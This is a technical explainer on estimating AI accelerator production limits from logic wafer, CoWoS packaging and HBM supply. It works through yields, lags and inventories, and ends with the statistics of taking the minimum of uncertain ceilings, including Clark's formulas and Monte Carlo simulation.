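If the memory supply tripled while Nvidia moved from the H100 to the B300, it would support fewer GPUs than before, but the new GPUs would do more work. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a million gigabytes of memory supports about 8,200 H100e as B300s, compared with 6,700 as H200s and 11,900 as H100s. The H200 provides the least arithmetic per gigabyte of the three, because it needs 76% more memory than the H100 and adds no arithmetic speed.

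Other designers are also increasing the memory on each chip. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, put the increase from AMD's MI350 to its MI400 at 50%. They expected Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much memory as Rubin, though Nvidia has since considered much smaller configurations.

Counting stacks can hide these increases. The B200 and B300 both have eight stacks, but each stack holds 24 GB in the B200 and 36 GB in the B300. Huawei lists two versions of the Ascend 950DT, each with four stacks. Epoch AI infers that each stack has eight layers of memory dies in the 96 GB version and twelve in the 144 GB version. It estimates that Chinese-made HBM could support 240,000 of the 96 GB version in 2026. The same number of gigabytes would support only 160,000 of the 144 GB version.

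Whether to count stacks or gigabytes depends on what limits the memory maker's output. If it is short of memory dies, gigabytes are the better unit, because a twelve-layer stack uses 50% more dies than an eight-layer stack. If it has plenty of dies but can assemble only a certain number of stacks, stacks are the better unit. Suppose the invented chip maker switched from 24 GB to 36 GB stacks. Its HBM ceiling would fall from 0.950 million chips to 0.633 million if its supply of gigabytes were fixed, but would not change if its supply of stacks were fixed.

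### Packages per wafer

Packages have been growing too, so fewer fit on each packaging wafer. Engineers measure them in reticles. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* gives as 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². According to SemiWiki, TSMC's interposers are growing from 3.3 reticles to more than 14 by 2029.

Dividing the usable area of a 300 mm wafer by the area of the interposer gives an upper limit of 23 packages per wafer for a 3.3-reticle interposer, 14 for a 5.5-reticle one and 5 for a 14-reticle one. The true numbers are lower because rectangular interposers don't fill a circular wafer. As interposers grow, packaging capacity could therefore double in wafers but support fewer packages, although each would hold more silicon.

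To estimate packages per wafer, Epoch AI adds the area of the logic dies to that of the HBM stacks, which are 11 by 11 mm each, estimates the size of interposer they need, and works out how many interposers fit on a wafer. Dividing the number of chips a company makes by the number of packaging wafers it uses gives a rough check. *瑞银报告*, on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reports a forecast by the bank UBS that Nvidia will need 678,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and make more than 7.4 million GPUs. That is about 11 GPUs per wafer.

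The same check on 2025 shows that dividing GPU sales by wafers used can understate the number of GPUs per wafer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers and sold 4.5 million GPUs, or about 12 per wafer. But Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of the year. Including them raises the figure to nearly 14, and including GPUs still in production would raise it further.

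### Disclosures and guesses

Designers publish how much memory their chips have, and anyone with a chip can check its other physical features. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) confirms the number of dies and stacks in a B200 taken from a server. Counting stacks by eye, however, would overstate the standard H100's use of HBM by 20%. The chip has places for six stacks, but SemiAnalysis reports that only five hold working 16 GB stacks, while the sixth holds a blank piece of silicon for support.

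Yields are much harder to check, and manufacturers rarely publish them. Epoch AI warns that its yields, die sizes and packages per wafer are estimates, and that errors in them carry through to all its results. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that TSMC's 2-nanometre process had fewer defects than three earlier processes at the same stage of development, but this ranking doesn't give a value for D in the yield formula.

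TrendForce (2026) reports that in August 2026 Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said yields for 5.5-reticle CoWoS packaging were consistently above 98%, and as high as 99% for some products. TSMC has an interest in quoting a high number, but its figure is still better evidence about current production than an outsider's estimated range.

| Quantity | Published figure | Basis |
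|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 80 GB (H100) to 288 GB (B300) | Product specifications |
| Die area | 814 mm² (H100), about 800 mm² per die (B200) | Analysts' figures, which a teardown can check |
| Die yield, leading-edge processes | 50–85% | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Die yield, B200 | 40–70%, most likely 60% | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Packages per wafer, Nvidia in 2026 | about 11 | Implied by UBS's forecast |
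| Packaging yield, CoWoS-S | 95–99% | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Packaging yield, B200 (CoWoS-L) | 65–95% | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Packaging yield, 5.5-reticle CoWoS | above 98% | TSMC's statement |
| Packaging yield, Huawei | 80% | Epoch AI's assumption |

CoWoS-S uses a single silicon interposer, while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia adopted with Blackwell, connects the dies through small silicon bridges. CoWoS-L yields were poor at first, but Epoch AI reports that a design change fixed the problem by late 2024 and that yields improved further in 2025. Yield therefore depends on the production date as well as the product. The low end of the B200 yield range may suit the first months of production, but it would greatly overstate the memory lost in 2026.

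The choice of packaging supplier also affects how much memory a chip uses. Focus Taiwan mentions a reported yield of about 90% for EMIB-T, Intel's rival to CoWoS. A designer moving from a 98% yield to a 90% yield would need 9% more HBM to make the same number of finished chips.

Figures for chips per logic wafer also depend on which parts they count. Chiam and colleagues estimate that 25% of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026, about 109,000 wafers, could instead make 0.7 million Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. That implies about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. Counting only the two large dies in each Rubin, a wafer would make about 17 at a 60% die yield and 95% packaging yield. The estimate of 6 may be much lower because it also includes Rubin's separate input-output dies and the server CPUs and network switches made on the same process.

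### How errors change the answer

The next table shows how some plausible mistakes would change the invented maker's ceilings. In each row, the supplies are the same and the analyst makes one mistake.

| Mistake | Logic ceiling (millions) | Packaging ceiling (millions) | HBM ceiling (millions) | Apparent limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.197 | 1.064 | 0.950 | HBM |
| Die yield of 50%, not 70% | 0.855 | 1.064 | 0.950 | Logic |
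| Packaging yield of 80%, not 95% | 1.008 | 0.896 | 0.800 | HBM |
| No packaging losses for HBM | 1.197 | 1.064 | 1.000 | HBM |
| One logic die per chip | 2.394 | 1.064 | 0.950 | HBM |
| Halving dies per wafer twice | 0.599 | 1.064 | 0.950 | Logic |
| Four stacks per chip | 1.197 | 1.064 | 1.900 | Packaging |

An error in the die yield estimate changes only the logic ceiling, so it can change which input is the limiting factor. Logic becomes the limit once die yield falls below about 56%. Epoch AI's range for the B200, 40% to 70%, includes that threshold. If die yield for the invented maker were equally uncertain, an analyst couldn't tell from these figures whether memory or logic limited the maker's output.

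An error in packaging yield moves all three ceilings by the same proportion. With a single design, it changes the estimate of output but not the limiting factor. At a yield of 80%, the maker would produce 0.800 million chips instead of 0.950 million, and HBM would still be the limit.

Dies and stacks are easy to miscount. Epoch AI's "dies per wafer" already allows for two dies per chip, so an analyst who halved it again would wrongly conclude that logic was the limit. An analyst who read that each logic die has four stacks beside it might enter four stacks for the whole two-die package and wrongly conclude that packaging was the limit. Product names can cause the same confusion. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages. The rack contains 72 GPUs under either name, so multiplying the number of racks by 144 would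 give twice Nvidia's actual output.

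## Estimating how much of each input is available

Each ceiling also depends on S, the amount of the input that arrives in a quarter, which suppliers rarely publish. TSMC reports its revenue but not its packaging capacity or its wafer counts for each process. Memory makers often report HBM together with their other products. Epoch AI therefore estimates logic supply from revenue, packaging supply from analysts' capacity reports, and HBM supply from market shares.

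A supplier's revenue shows how much of an input it sold, which is close to its capacity if the input has sold out. Revenue understates how much the supplier could have made when some of its production lines are idle.

### Logic wafers

Each quarter TSMC publishes the percentage of its wafer revenue that comes from each manufacturing process. Epoch AI converts this revenue into wafers:

world wafers = TSMC's revenue from the process ÷ price per wafer ÷ TSMC's market share

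In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. If TSMC had 90% of world capacity, the world total was about 445,000.

TSMC publishes the revenue, so most of the uncertainty is in the other two numbers. Epoch AI considers wafer prices from $17,000 to $22,000 plausible, which gives between 364,000 and 471,000 TSMC wafers. Epoch AI took the 90% from analysts' estimates that may include the older 7-nanometre process, so it allows for a range of 85% to 95%.

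An analyst studying chips designed for TSMC's process should skip the division by market share. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) explains that Samsung and Intel trail TSMC at 3 nanometres and that designers finalise most chips one to three years in advance. Nvidia couldn't have moved its production to the other 45,000 wafers at short notice.

SemiAnalysis has its own estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre shipments, and they are lower in every quarter of 2025:

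| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI (wafers) | SemiAnalysis (wafers) | Difference | Price that would match SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI suggests that the gap may exist because it uses a fixed price, while TSMC's average price varies with the mix of customers and process versions. The last column supports this, since an average price only 4% to 13% higher would remove the gap.

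Epoch AI's quarterly estimates stop at the end of 2025, according to its *AI chip components documentation*, but anyone can extend them. 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, reported that TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.72 billion and that 3-nanometre chips brought in 33% of its wafer revenue. Wafer revenue is smaller than total revenue, which also includes packaging and other services. If wafers make up about 85% of the total, roughly their share in late 2025, TSMC earned $13.1 billion from the 3-nanometre process. At $20,000 per wafer, that is about 655,000 wafers.

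This would be an increase of more than 60% in three quarters, which seems too fast. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues reported that TSMC was short of cleanroom space for new equipment. Part of the increase in revenue probably came from higher prices, so 655,000 is better treated as an upper estimate.

The list of processes also needs updating. Epoch AI counts 3- and 5-nanometre wafers, but AMD's MI400 uses 2-nanometre silicon for some of its dies. The 2-nanometre process brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC (2026), and 8% in the third.

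### Packaging wafers

For packaging, Epoch AI starts from analysts' reports of how many CoWoS wafers TSMC could process per month at the end of each year.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 14,500 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 37,500 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 100,000 |

It then assumes that capacity grew in a straight line between these dates and adds up the capacity for each month. At the midpoints, monthly capacity grew by about 2,700 wafers each month during 2025. TSMC could have processed about 125,000 wafers in the first quarter, 198,000 in the fourth, and 645,000 over the whole year.

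Multiplying the year-end rate by twelve would give 840,000, which is 30% too high, because TSMC didn't have that capacity for most of the year. This is an easy mistake because news reports usually quote the year-end rate. Assuming that capacity grew in a straight line is a simplification, since a factory may add capacity in large steps.

A production line's output can also be lower or higher than its reported capacity. The line may run below capacity while engineers bring it into service or while it waits for parts. It can run above its official capacity, as Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's 3-nanometre lines to do in the second half of 2026.

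More recent reports put packaging capacity above Epoch AI's range. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates 130,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. Replacing the 100,000 midpoint with this figure raises the year-end rate by 30%, but total 2026 output by only 18%, from 1.02 million wafers to 1.2 million. The higher total fits slightly better with UBS's forecast that Nvidia will need 678,000 wafers in 2026. That would be 57% of 1.2 million, close to Nvidia's share in 2025, but 66% of 1.02 million.

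The sources for these packaging figures are weaker than those for the other two inputs. AsiaAI.FYI's article summarises a report from a Taiwanese technology site. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes a forecast of at least 200,000 wafers per month in 2027 to "market chatter". TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to expand capacity by over 60% by 2027 but doesn't give the starting point. Growth of 60% would give 112,000 wafers per month from the late-2025 level of 70,000, or 208,000 from 130,000.

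Statements about shortages are more consistent, but they contain no quantities. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that CoWoS capacity remained extremely tight (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Supply-chain sources gave a similar account in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). These statements suggest that TSMC is using nearly all its capacity, so capacity should be a fair guide to output. But counting only TSMC's lines leaves out companies such as SPIL and Amkor, which take some of the packaging work TSMC can't handle.

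### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI estimates world HBM supply in dollars from the sales of one supplier:

world HBM sales = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the market

Micron's HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025. If its market share was 21%, world sales were about $9.5 billion, which is Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter. If its share was 19%, world sales were about $10.5 billion, so an error of two percentage points changes the answer by about a tenth. That error matters less for SK Hynix, which has a much larger share, but its HBM revenue takes an extra step to estimate. Epoch AI multiplies the company's revenue from all DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, by the fraction that came from HBM. SK Hynix put that fraction at about 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth.

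Epoch AI picks the most informative supplier for each quarter and compares the results with Micron's estimates of the annual market:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Sum | Micron's annual figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5bn | $3.5bn | $4.9bn | $7.5bn | $18.4bn | $18bn |
| 2025 | $6.5bn | $7.9bn | $9.5bn | $11.2bn | $35.1bn | $35bn |

Epoch AI used the annual figures to keep the quarterly ones consistent, so the close match isn't independent evidence. Goldman Sachs's separate estimate of $36 billion for 2025 is a better check. Micron also revised its estimate of the 2024 market from $16 billion in December 2024 to about $18 billion six months later, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*.

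The method gives less consistent results for 2026. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein used South Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung, up 33% from the second quarter, and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, up 11%. These figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK Hynix. The research firm Counterpoint put Samsung's share of the second-quarter market at 33% and SK Hynix's at 50%. Dividing revenue by share gives a second-quarter world market of $19.8 billion from Samsung's figures but $13.7 billion from SK Hynix's.

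The two answers can't both be right, because Bernstein has the two companies almost level in the second quarter, while Counterpoint has SK Hynix 50% larger than Samsung. Dividing the two companies' combined revenue by their combined share gives a second-quarter market of about $16 billion, which is a reasonable compromise. If their combined share stayed the same, the third-quarter market was about $20 billion. The shares are only approximate, since with Micron's 18% they add up to 101%, as EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) points out.

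Using SK Hynix's old HBM fraction of 40% would give a far worse estimate. The company's DRAM revenue reached $55.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*), so the old fraction would put its HBM revenue at $22 billion, nearly three times Bernstein's estimate. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that HBM now appears to bring in only about 14% of the company's DRAM revenue.

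Price changes distort any supply estimate in dollars, since a higher price raises the market's value without adding any memory. Figures from Chiam and colleagues allow a direct estimate of the quantity. They calculated that 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM would equal nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026, which puts HBM demand at about 35 billion gigabits, or 4.3 billion gigabytes. This is just under 9% of the total DRAM demand that their figures imply. Silicon Almanac cites a similar estimate from TrendForce, that HBM will make up 9% of DRAM supply by the end of 2026.

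The dollar forecasts are broadly compatible with that quantity. In December 2025 Micron expected the HBM market to grow by about 40% a year, according to MarketBeat (2025), which would make it $49 billion in 2026. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that Micron later changed the year it expected the market to pass $100 billion from 2028 to 2027. Steady growth to that level implies about $59 billion in 2026, or $14 per gigabyte, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the memory in a B200. The estimates for the second and third quarters already total $36 billion, so the full-year figure may well be higher.

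### Manufacturing lags

Companies use a chip's parts weeks before they sell the chip. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale and that the dies and HBM enter packaging about 8 weeks before. A quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch AI assigns 10/13 (77%) of the logic in a quarter's chips to the previous quarter and the rest to the same quarter. For HBM and packaging, it assigns two-thirds to the previous quarter. If the invented maker sold 900,000 chips in the second quarter, it would have used first-quarter HBM for 600,000 of them and second-quarter HBM for 300,000.

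The lag matters because supply is growing quickly. An earlier version of the model shifted supply instead of demand. Moving the supply period back 8 weeks cut Epoch AI's estimate of the HBM available for 2025's chips from $35 billion to $31.6 billion. An analyst can shift either supply or demand, but shifting both would apply the lag twice.

Each lag has to start at the point where supply is measured. TSMC's revenue reflects wafers it has finished and shipped, so the logic lag begins when the wafer is complete. Packaging capacity measures room on the production line, so the packaging lag begins when the chip enters the line.

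All these lags are approximate. Epoch AI's industry sources give 8 to 14 weeks for logic, 6 to 10 for packaging and 8 to 16 for HBM. Epoch AI's documents differ on logic, with 10 weeks in the current methodology, 12 in its FAQ and 16 in the earlier version. A 12-week lag would assign 92% of the logic to the previous quarter, compared with 77% for a 10-week lag. The choice of lag affects annual totals much less, because most of the shifted wafers stay within the same year.

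### Stocks and unsold chips

A company can store an input and use it later, but the analyst should count it as supply only once. Suppose the invented maker receives 8.0 million HBM stacks in each of two quarters and saves 0.5 million from the first to use in the second. It can use 7.5 million and then 8.5 million, for a total of 16 million. An analyst who counted the saved stacks in both quarters would get 16.5 million and overestimate output by about 59,000 chips.

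Unsold chips cause the opposite error. They have used up logic, packaging and memory but don't appear in sales figures, so an analyst who estimates input use from sales alone will count those inputs as unused.

In April 2025, for example, the US restricted exports of the H20, a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia reduced the recorded value of its H20 inventory by $1.9 billion. Companies value inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI divided that amount by its estimate of the H20's component cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Press reports had given the same range. Nvidia finished most of these chips in early 2025, but many of their parts came from late-2024 supply.

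Nvidia also had roughly 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. They contain 99 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 340,000 B300s before packaging losses. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished 45% of them in the third quarter and spreads the rest over the other three quarters. Selling these chips will use no new inputs, so Nvidia's sales in a later year could exceed that year's ceiling.

For chips still in production, Epoch AI uses Nvidia's January 2026 balance sheet, which listed $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of half-finished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. It assumes that about 75% of the inventory is for GPUs and that HBM makes up half the value of the raw materials, which would mean Nvidia had about $1.4 billion of HBM waiting for use. Epoch AI also assumes that 70% of the half-finished chips already contained HBM, up from 50% in an earlier version of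 its estimate. Nvidia doesn't disclose any of these fractions.

Epoch AI leaves AMD's half-finished chips out of its inventory adjustment to avoid counting chips twice. AMD's sales for the first quarter of 2026 were already available, and they included many of the chips that had been half finished at the end of 2025. Outside partners hold Google's and Amazon's unfinished chips, so Epoch AI can't estimate them from the two companies' balance sheets. It projects the companies' early 2026 volumes from other evidence, and thinks it probably underestimates the inputs they used.

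### Checks against other estimates

Few outsiders estimate total packaging supply, but several estimate how many CoWoS wafers each designer used. Epoch AI compares these with its own figures:

| CoWoS wafers used | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | Epoch AI's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | −3% |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | +9% |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | +6% |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | −27% |
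| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | −16% |

JP Morgan's and Epoch AI's estimates are within 10% of each other for Nvidia and AMD. They are further apart for Google, perhaps because JP Morgan counts all of Broadcom's wafers, some of which may be for other customers such as Meta. Global Semi Research estimates about 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025, which is almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

This agreement is encouraging, but the estimates may not be fully independent. Analysts who follow TSMC often hear from the same suppliers, and an error in a widely repeated figure could appear in all their estimates. Epoch AI, for instance, uses SemiWiki's figures both to estimate capacity and to check its results for AMD and Google.

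### The unattributed remainder

The "Other" remainder is the supply that Epoch AI doesn't attribute to the four US designers. It can include inputs that other designers used, idle capacity, stocks held by manufacturing partners and errors in the estimates.

For late 2024, an estimate of Samsung's exports supports reports of Chinese stockpiling. The HBM remainder in the fourth quarter was about $2.65 billion, or 36% of world supply by the current methodology (38% in the FAQ). SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December, just before US export controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that these were mostly 16-gigabyte stacks at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, which makes them worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or half to nearly two-thirds of the remainder. In the next quarter, with the controls in force, the remainder fell to $940 million,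 or 15% of supply.

The remainder would have been hard to interpret without the export estimate, because the four designers used 64% to 68% of HBM throughout 2024, which left around a third of supply even before the rush. The change is clearer in dollars, as the remainder rose by roughly $1 billion from the third quarter to the fourth. The export estimate depends on the capacity of the stacks. If each had held 24 gigabytes, Samsung's exports would have been worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion, nearly the whole remainder.

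The remainder is a small difference between two large estimates, so modest errors in either can change it a lot. Epoch AI and TrendForce differ by no more than three percentage points on any one designer's share of HBM in 2025. But Epoch AI's shares for the four designers add up to 90%, leaving 10%, while TrendForce's add up to 95%, leaving 5%.

### The invented maker's supplies

An analyst could estimate the invented maker's quarterly supplies from its spending on logic and HBM and from reports about its packaging line:

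| Input | Evidence | Supply per quarter | Use per chip | Ceiling (millions of chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | $1.2 billion spent at $20,000 per wafer | 60,000 wafers | 1 ÷ 19.95 wafers | 1.197 |
| Packaging | Capacity of 22,000, 23,000 and 25,000 wafers in successive months | 70,000 wafers | 1 ÷ 15.2 wafers | 1.064 |
| HBM | $2.88 billion spent at $360 per stack | 8.0 million stacks | 8.42 stacks | 0.950 |

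These are the three ceilings from the original example, with HBM as the limiting factor. The maker would sell most of the resulting chips in the following quarter because of the manufacturing lags.

Multiplying the last month's packaging capacity by three would give 75,000 wafers, enough for 1.140 million chips, and HBM would still be the limit. The assumed price of HBM matters more. The figure of $360 per stack is based on 24 gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. If the maker paid less than about $13.40 per gigabyte, the same spending would have bought enough memory for more than the 1.064 million chips that packaging allows, and packaging would be the limiting factor.

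## Taking the minimum when every estimate is uncertain

The invented maker's lowest estimated ceiling is 0.950 million chips, set by HBM. Its expected output is lower because all three ceilings are uncertain. If the true packaging or logic ceiling is below 0.950 million, output will be too, even if the HBM estimate is exactly right.

Suppose a chip needs two inputs, and each independently has an even chance of allowing 0.9 million or 1.1 million chips. Each input allows 1.0 million on average, but output reaches 1.1 million only when both inputs allow it, which happens in one case out of four. In the other three it is 0.9 million, so expected output is 0.95 million.

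Output can't exceed any input's ceiling, so average output can't exceed any input's average ceiling. *Useful Bounds on the Expected Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (Ross, 2003) gives the corresponding rule for maximums, that the expected maximum of several quantities is at least the largest of their means. Both rules follow from Jensen's inequality. Average output equals the lowest average ceiling only if the same input has the lowest ceiling in every possible case.

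The gap depends on how uncertain the ceilings are, which analysts usually measure by the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean. *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum of Three Independent Normals* gives the expected maximum of three independent normal quantities with the same mean and standard deviation as 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations above the mean. The expected minimum is the same distance below it. Three such ceilings with a mean of 1.0 million chips and a standard deviation of 0.15 million give an expected output of about 0.87 million.

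| Number of such ceilings | Expected output (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.915 |
| 3 | 0.873 |
| 5 | 0.826 |
| 10 | 0.769 |

Adding an input to the list lowers expected output much less if its ceiling is well above the lowest. If the ceilings have equal standard deviations, adding a second lowers expected output by 0.56 standard deviations when its mean equals the first's, but by only 0.05 when its mean is two standard deviations higher.

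The correction for uncertainty lowers the analyst's estimate but doesn't change what the factory makes. The maker may well produce more than 0.950 million chips, because that figure is an average over all the values the ceilings might have.

### The same bias in project schedules

Project planners have the same problem with maximums, because a milestone that needs several tasks can't happen until the last one is finished. If two independent tasks each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%, and with a third such task it falls to 22%. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US government's audit office, calls the added risk "merge bias". It describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 tasks leading into it. If each task had independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the milestone would have had only a 56%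 chance of being on time.

PERT, a widely used planning method, replaces each task's uncertain duration with its average and then finds the longest chain of tasks, called the critical path. In an example from PMI's *Project schedule risk analysis*, PERT predicts that three chains will merge after 21 days, but on average they merge after 24.

Planning from averages can also identify the wrong bottleneck. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* lists this as a known fault of PERT, alongside optimistic completion dates. In *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, Van Slyke (1963) gives an example in which the chain with the longest average duration was the longest only 27% of the time. A task outside that chain was on the longest chain 72% of the time, because several other chains ran through it.

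This could happen with chips too. Suppose HBM has a ceiling of 0.95 million and packaging consists of four steps, each with a ceiling of 1.0 million. If all five estimates have independent errors of 15%, HBM has the lowest central estimate but is the limiting factor in only about 28% of cases. One of the packaging steps is the limit in the other 72%.

### Clark's formulas

For two inputs, an analyst can calculate expected output directly. *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables* (Clark, 1961) gives formulas for the greater of two normal variables, which may have different means and standard deviations and may be correlated. The smaller of two numbers is minus the greater of their negatives, so reversing some signs gives the formulas for the minimum. *Exact Distribution of the Max/Min of Two Gaussian Random Variables* (Nadarajah and Kotz, 2008) gives both versions.

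Call the means of the two ceilings μ₁ and μ₂, their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between them ρ. Then

θ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

α = (μ₂ − μ₁) ÷ θ

expected output = μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) − θφ(α)

θ is the standard deviation of the gap between the two ceilings, and α is the average gap measured in units of θ. Φ(α) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below α, and φ(α) is the height of the bell curve at α. Φ(α) is also the probability that the first input is the limiting factor.

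Suppose the invented maker's HBM and packaging ceilings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15%. That is 0.1425 million chips for HBM and 0.1596 million for packaging, so θ is 0.214 million. The average gap between the ceilings is 0.114 million, so α is 0.533, Φ(α) is 0.703 and φ(α) is 0.346. Then

expected output = 0.950 × 0.703 + 1.064 × 0.297 − 0.214 × 0.346 = 0.910 million

HBM is therefore the limiting factor in about 70% of cases and packaging in about 30%. Expected output is about 40,000 chips below the HBM ceiling.

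These probabilities change the value of extra supply. When the figures were treated as exact, 10% more HBM raised the maker's output by 10%, and more packaging would have added nothing. If each ceiling keeps its 15% error, 10% more HBM raises expected output by only about 6%, because packaging is often already the limit or becomes the limit before all the extra HBM is used. Adding 10% more packaging instead raises expected output by about 2%. A buyer unsure which input is scarce may have reason to order some of both.

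Clark offered an approximation for three or more inputs. The analyst finds the mean and standard deviation of the minimum of two ceilings, treats that minimum as normally distributed, and combines it with the third ceiling. Adding the logic ceiling of 1.197 million, also with a 15% error, lowers the maker's expected output from 0.910 million to 0.900 million. The exact formula for three independent normals gives the same answer to three decimal places.

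The approximation works well here partly because the three standard deviations are similar. The maximum or minimum of two normal variables is not normal, and Nadarajah and Kotz found that treating it as normal works very poorly when the standard deviations are far apart.

### Simulating the minimum

Real ceilings are products and quotients of several uncertain numbers, and few of them follow a bell curve. A Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly chosen values, avoids the need for a formula. To simulate the minimum, the analyst should:

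1. Give each uncertain quantity, such as a yield, a price or a supply figure, a range and a distribution based on the evidence gathered earlier.
2. Draw one value for every quantity.
3. Calculate the ceiling for each input from those values.
4. Take the lowest ceiling as the output for that run, and record which input set it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.
6. Report the average output, a range such as the 5th to 95th percentile, and the share of runs in which each input was the limit.

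Three made-up runs for the invented maker, each with 60,000 logic wafers, might look like this:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 66% | 73% | 50% |
| Packaging yield | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Packaging wafers | 72,000 | 61,000 | 75,000 |
| HBM stacks (millions) | 7.6 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Logic ceiling (millions of chips) | 1.140 | 1.222 | 0.873 |
| Packaging ceiling (millions) | 1.106 | 0.908 | 1.164 |
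| HBM ceiling (millions) | 0.912 | 1.035 | 1.043 |
| Output (millions) | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.873 |
| Limiting factor | HBM | Packaging | Logic |

HBM has the lowest average ceiling over the three runs, at 0.997 million chips. Average output is only 0.898 million, because a different input limited output in each run. The analyst has to take the minimum within each run before averaging, because averaging the ceilings first would repeat the original error.

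If the three ceilings have independent, normal errors of 15%, a long simulation would give results close to these:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Average output | 0.900 million |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.70 to 1.09 million |
| Chance that output reaches 0.950 million | 35% |
| Chance that HBM is the limiting factor | 64% |
| Chance that packaging is the limiting factor | 27% |
| Chance that logic is the limiting factor | 9% |

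The last three rows are more informative than the name of one bottleneck. Project planners use a similar measure, which Van Slyke called the "criticality index": the probability that a task lies on the longest path. Van Slyke calculated that about 10,000 runs are enough for a 95% chance of estimating such a probability to within one percentage point. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an estimate from 100 runs could be off by ten points. More runs reduce only this sampling error and can't correct a wrong yield range.

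The shape of the distributions matters too. Van Slyke simulated one project with three shapes, using the same lowest, most likely and highest duration for each task. With beta distributions, which in this case kept most durations near the most likely value, the project took 67.0 time units on average. With triangular distributions it took 71.7, and with uniform ones, where every value in the range is equally likely, 77.6. The estimates based on average durations were too low by 1.0, 2.7 and 5.6 units respectively. But the same tasks had high criticality in all three versions, so an analyst who is unsure about the shapes may be able to trust the ranking of the inputs more than the output figure.

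### Errors that move together

So far the errors in the ceilings have been independent. If they are positively correlated, the ceilings tend to be too high or too low together, and it is less likely that one drops below another unexpectedly. Clark's formulas give these results for the maker's HBM and packaging ceilings:

| Correlation | HBM is the limit | Expected output (millions) | Standard deviation of output (millions) |
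|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67% | 0.893 | 0.111 |
| 0 | 70% | 0.910 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 0.930 | 0.137 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.949 | 0.143 |

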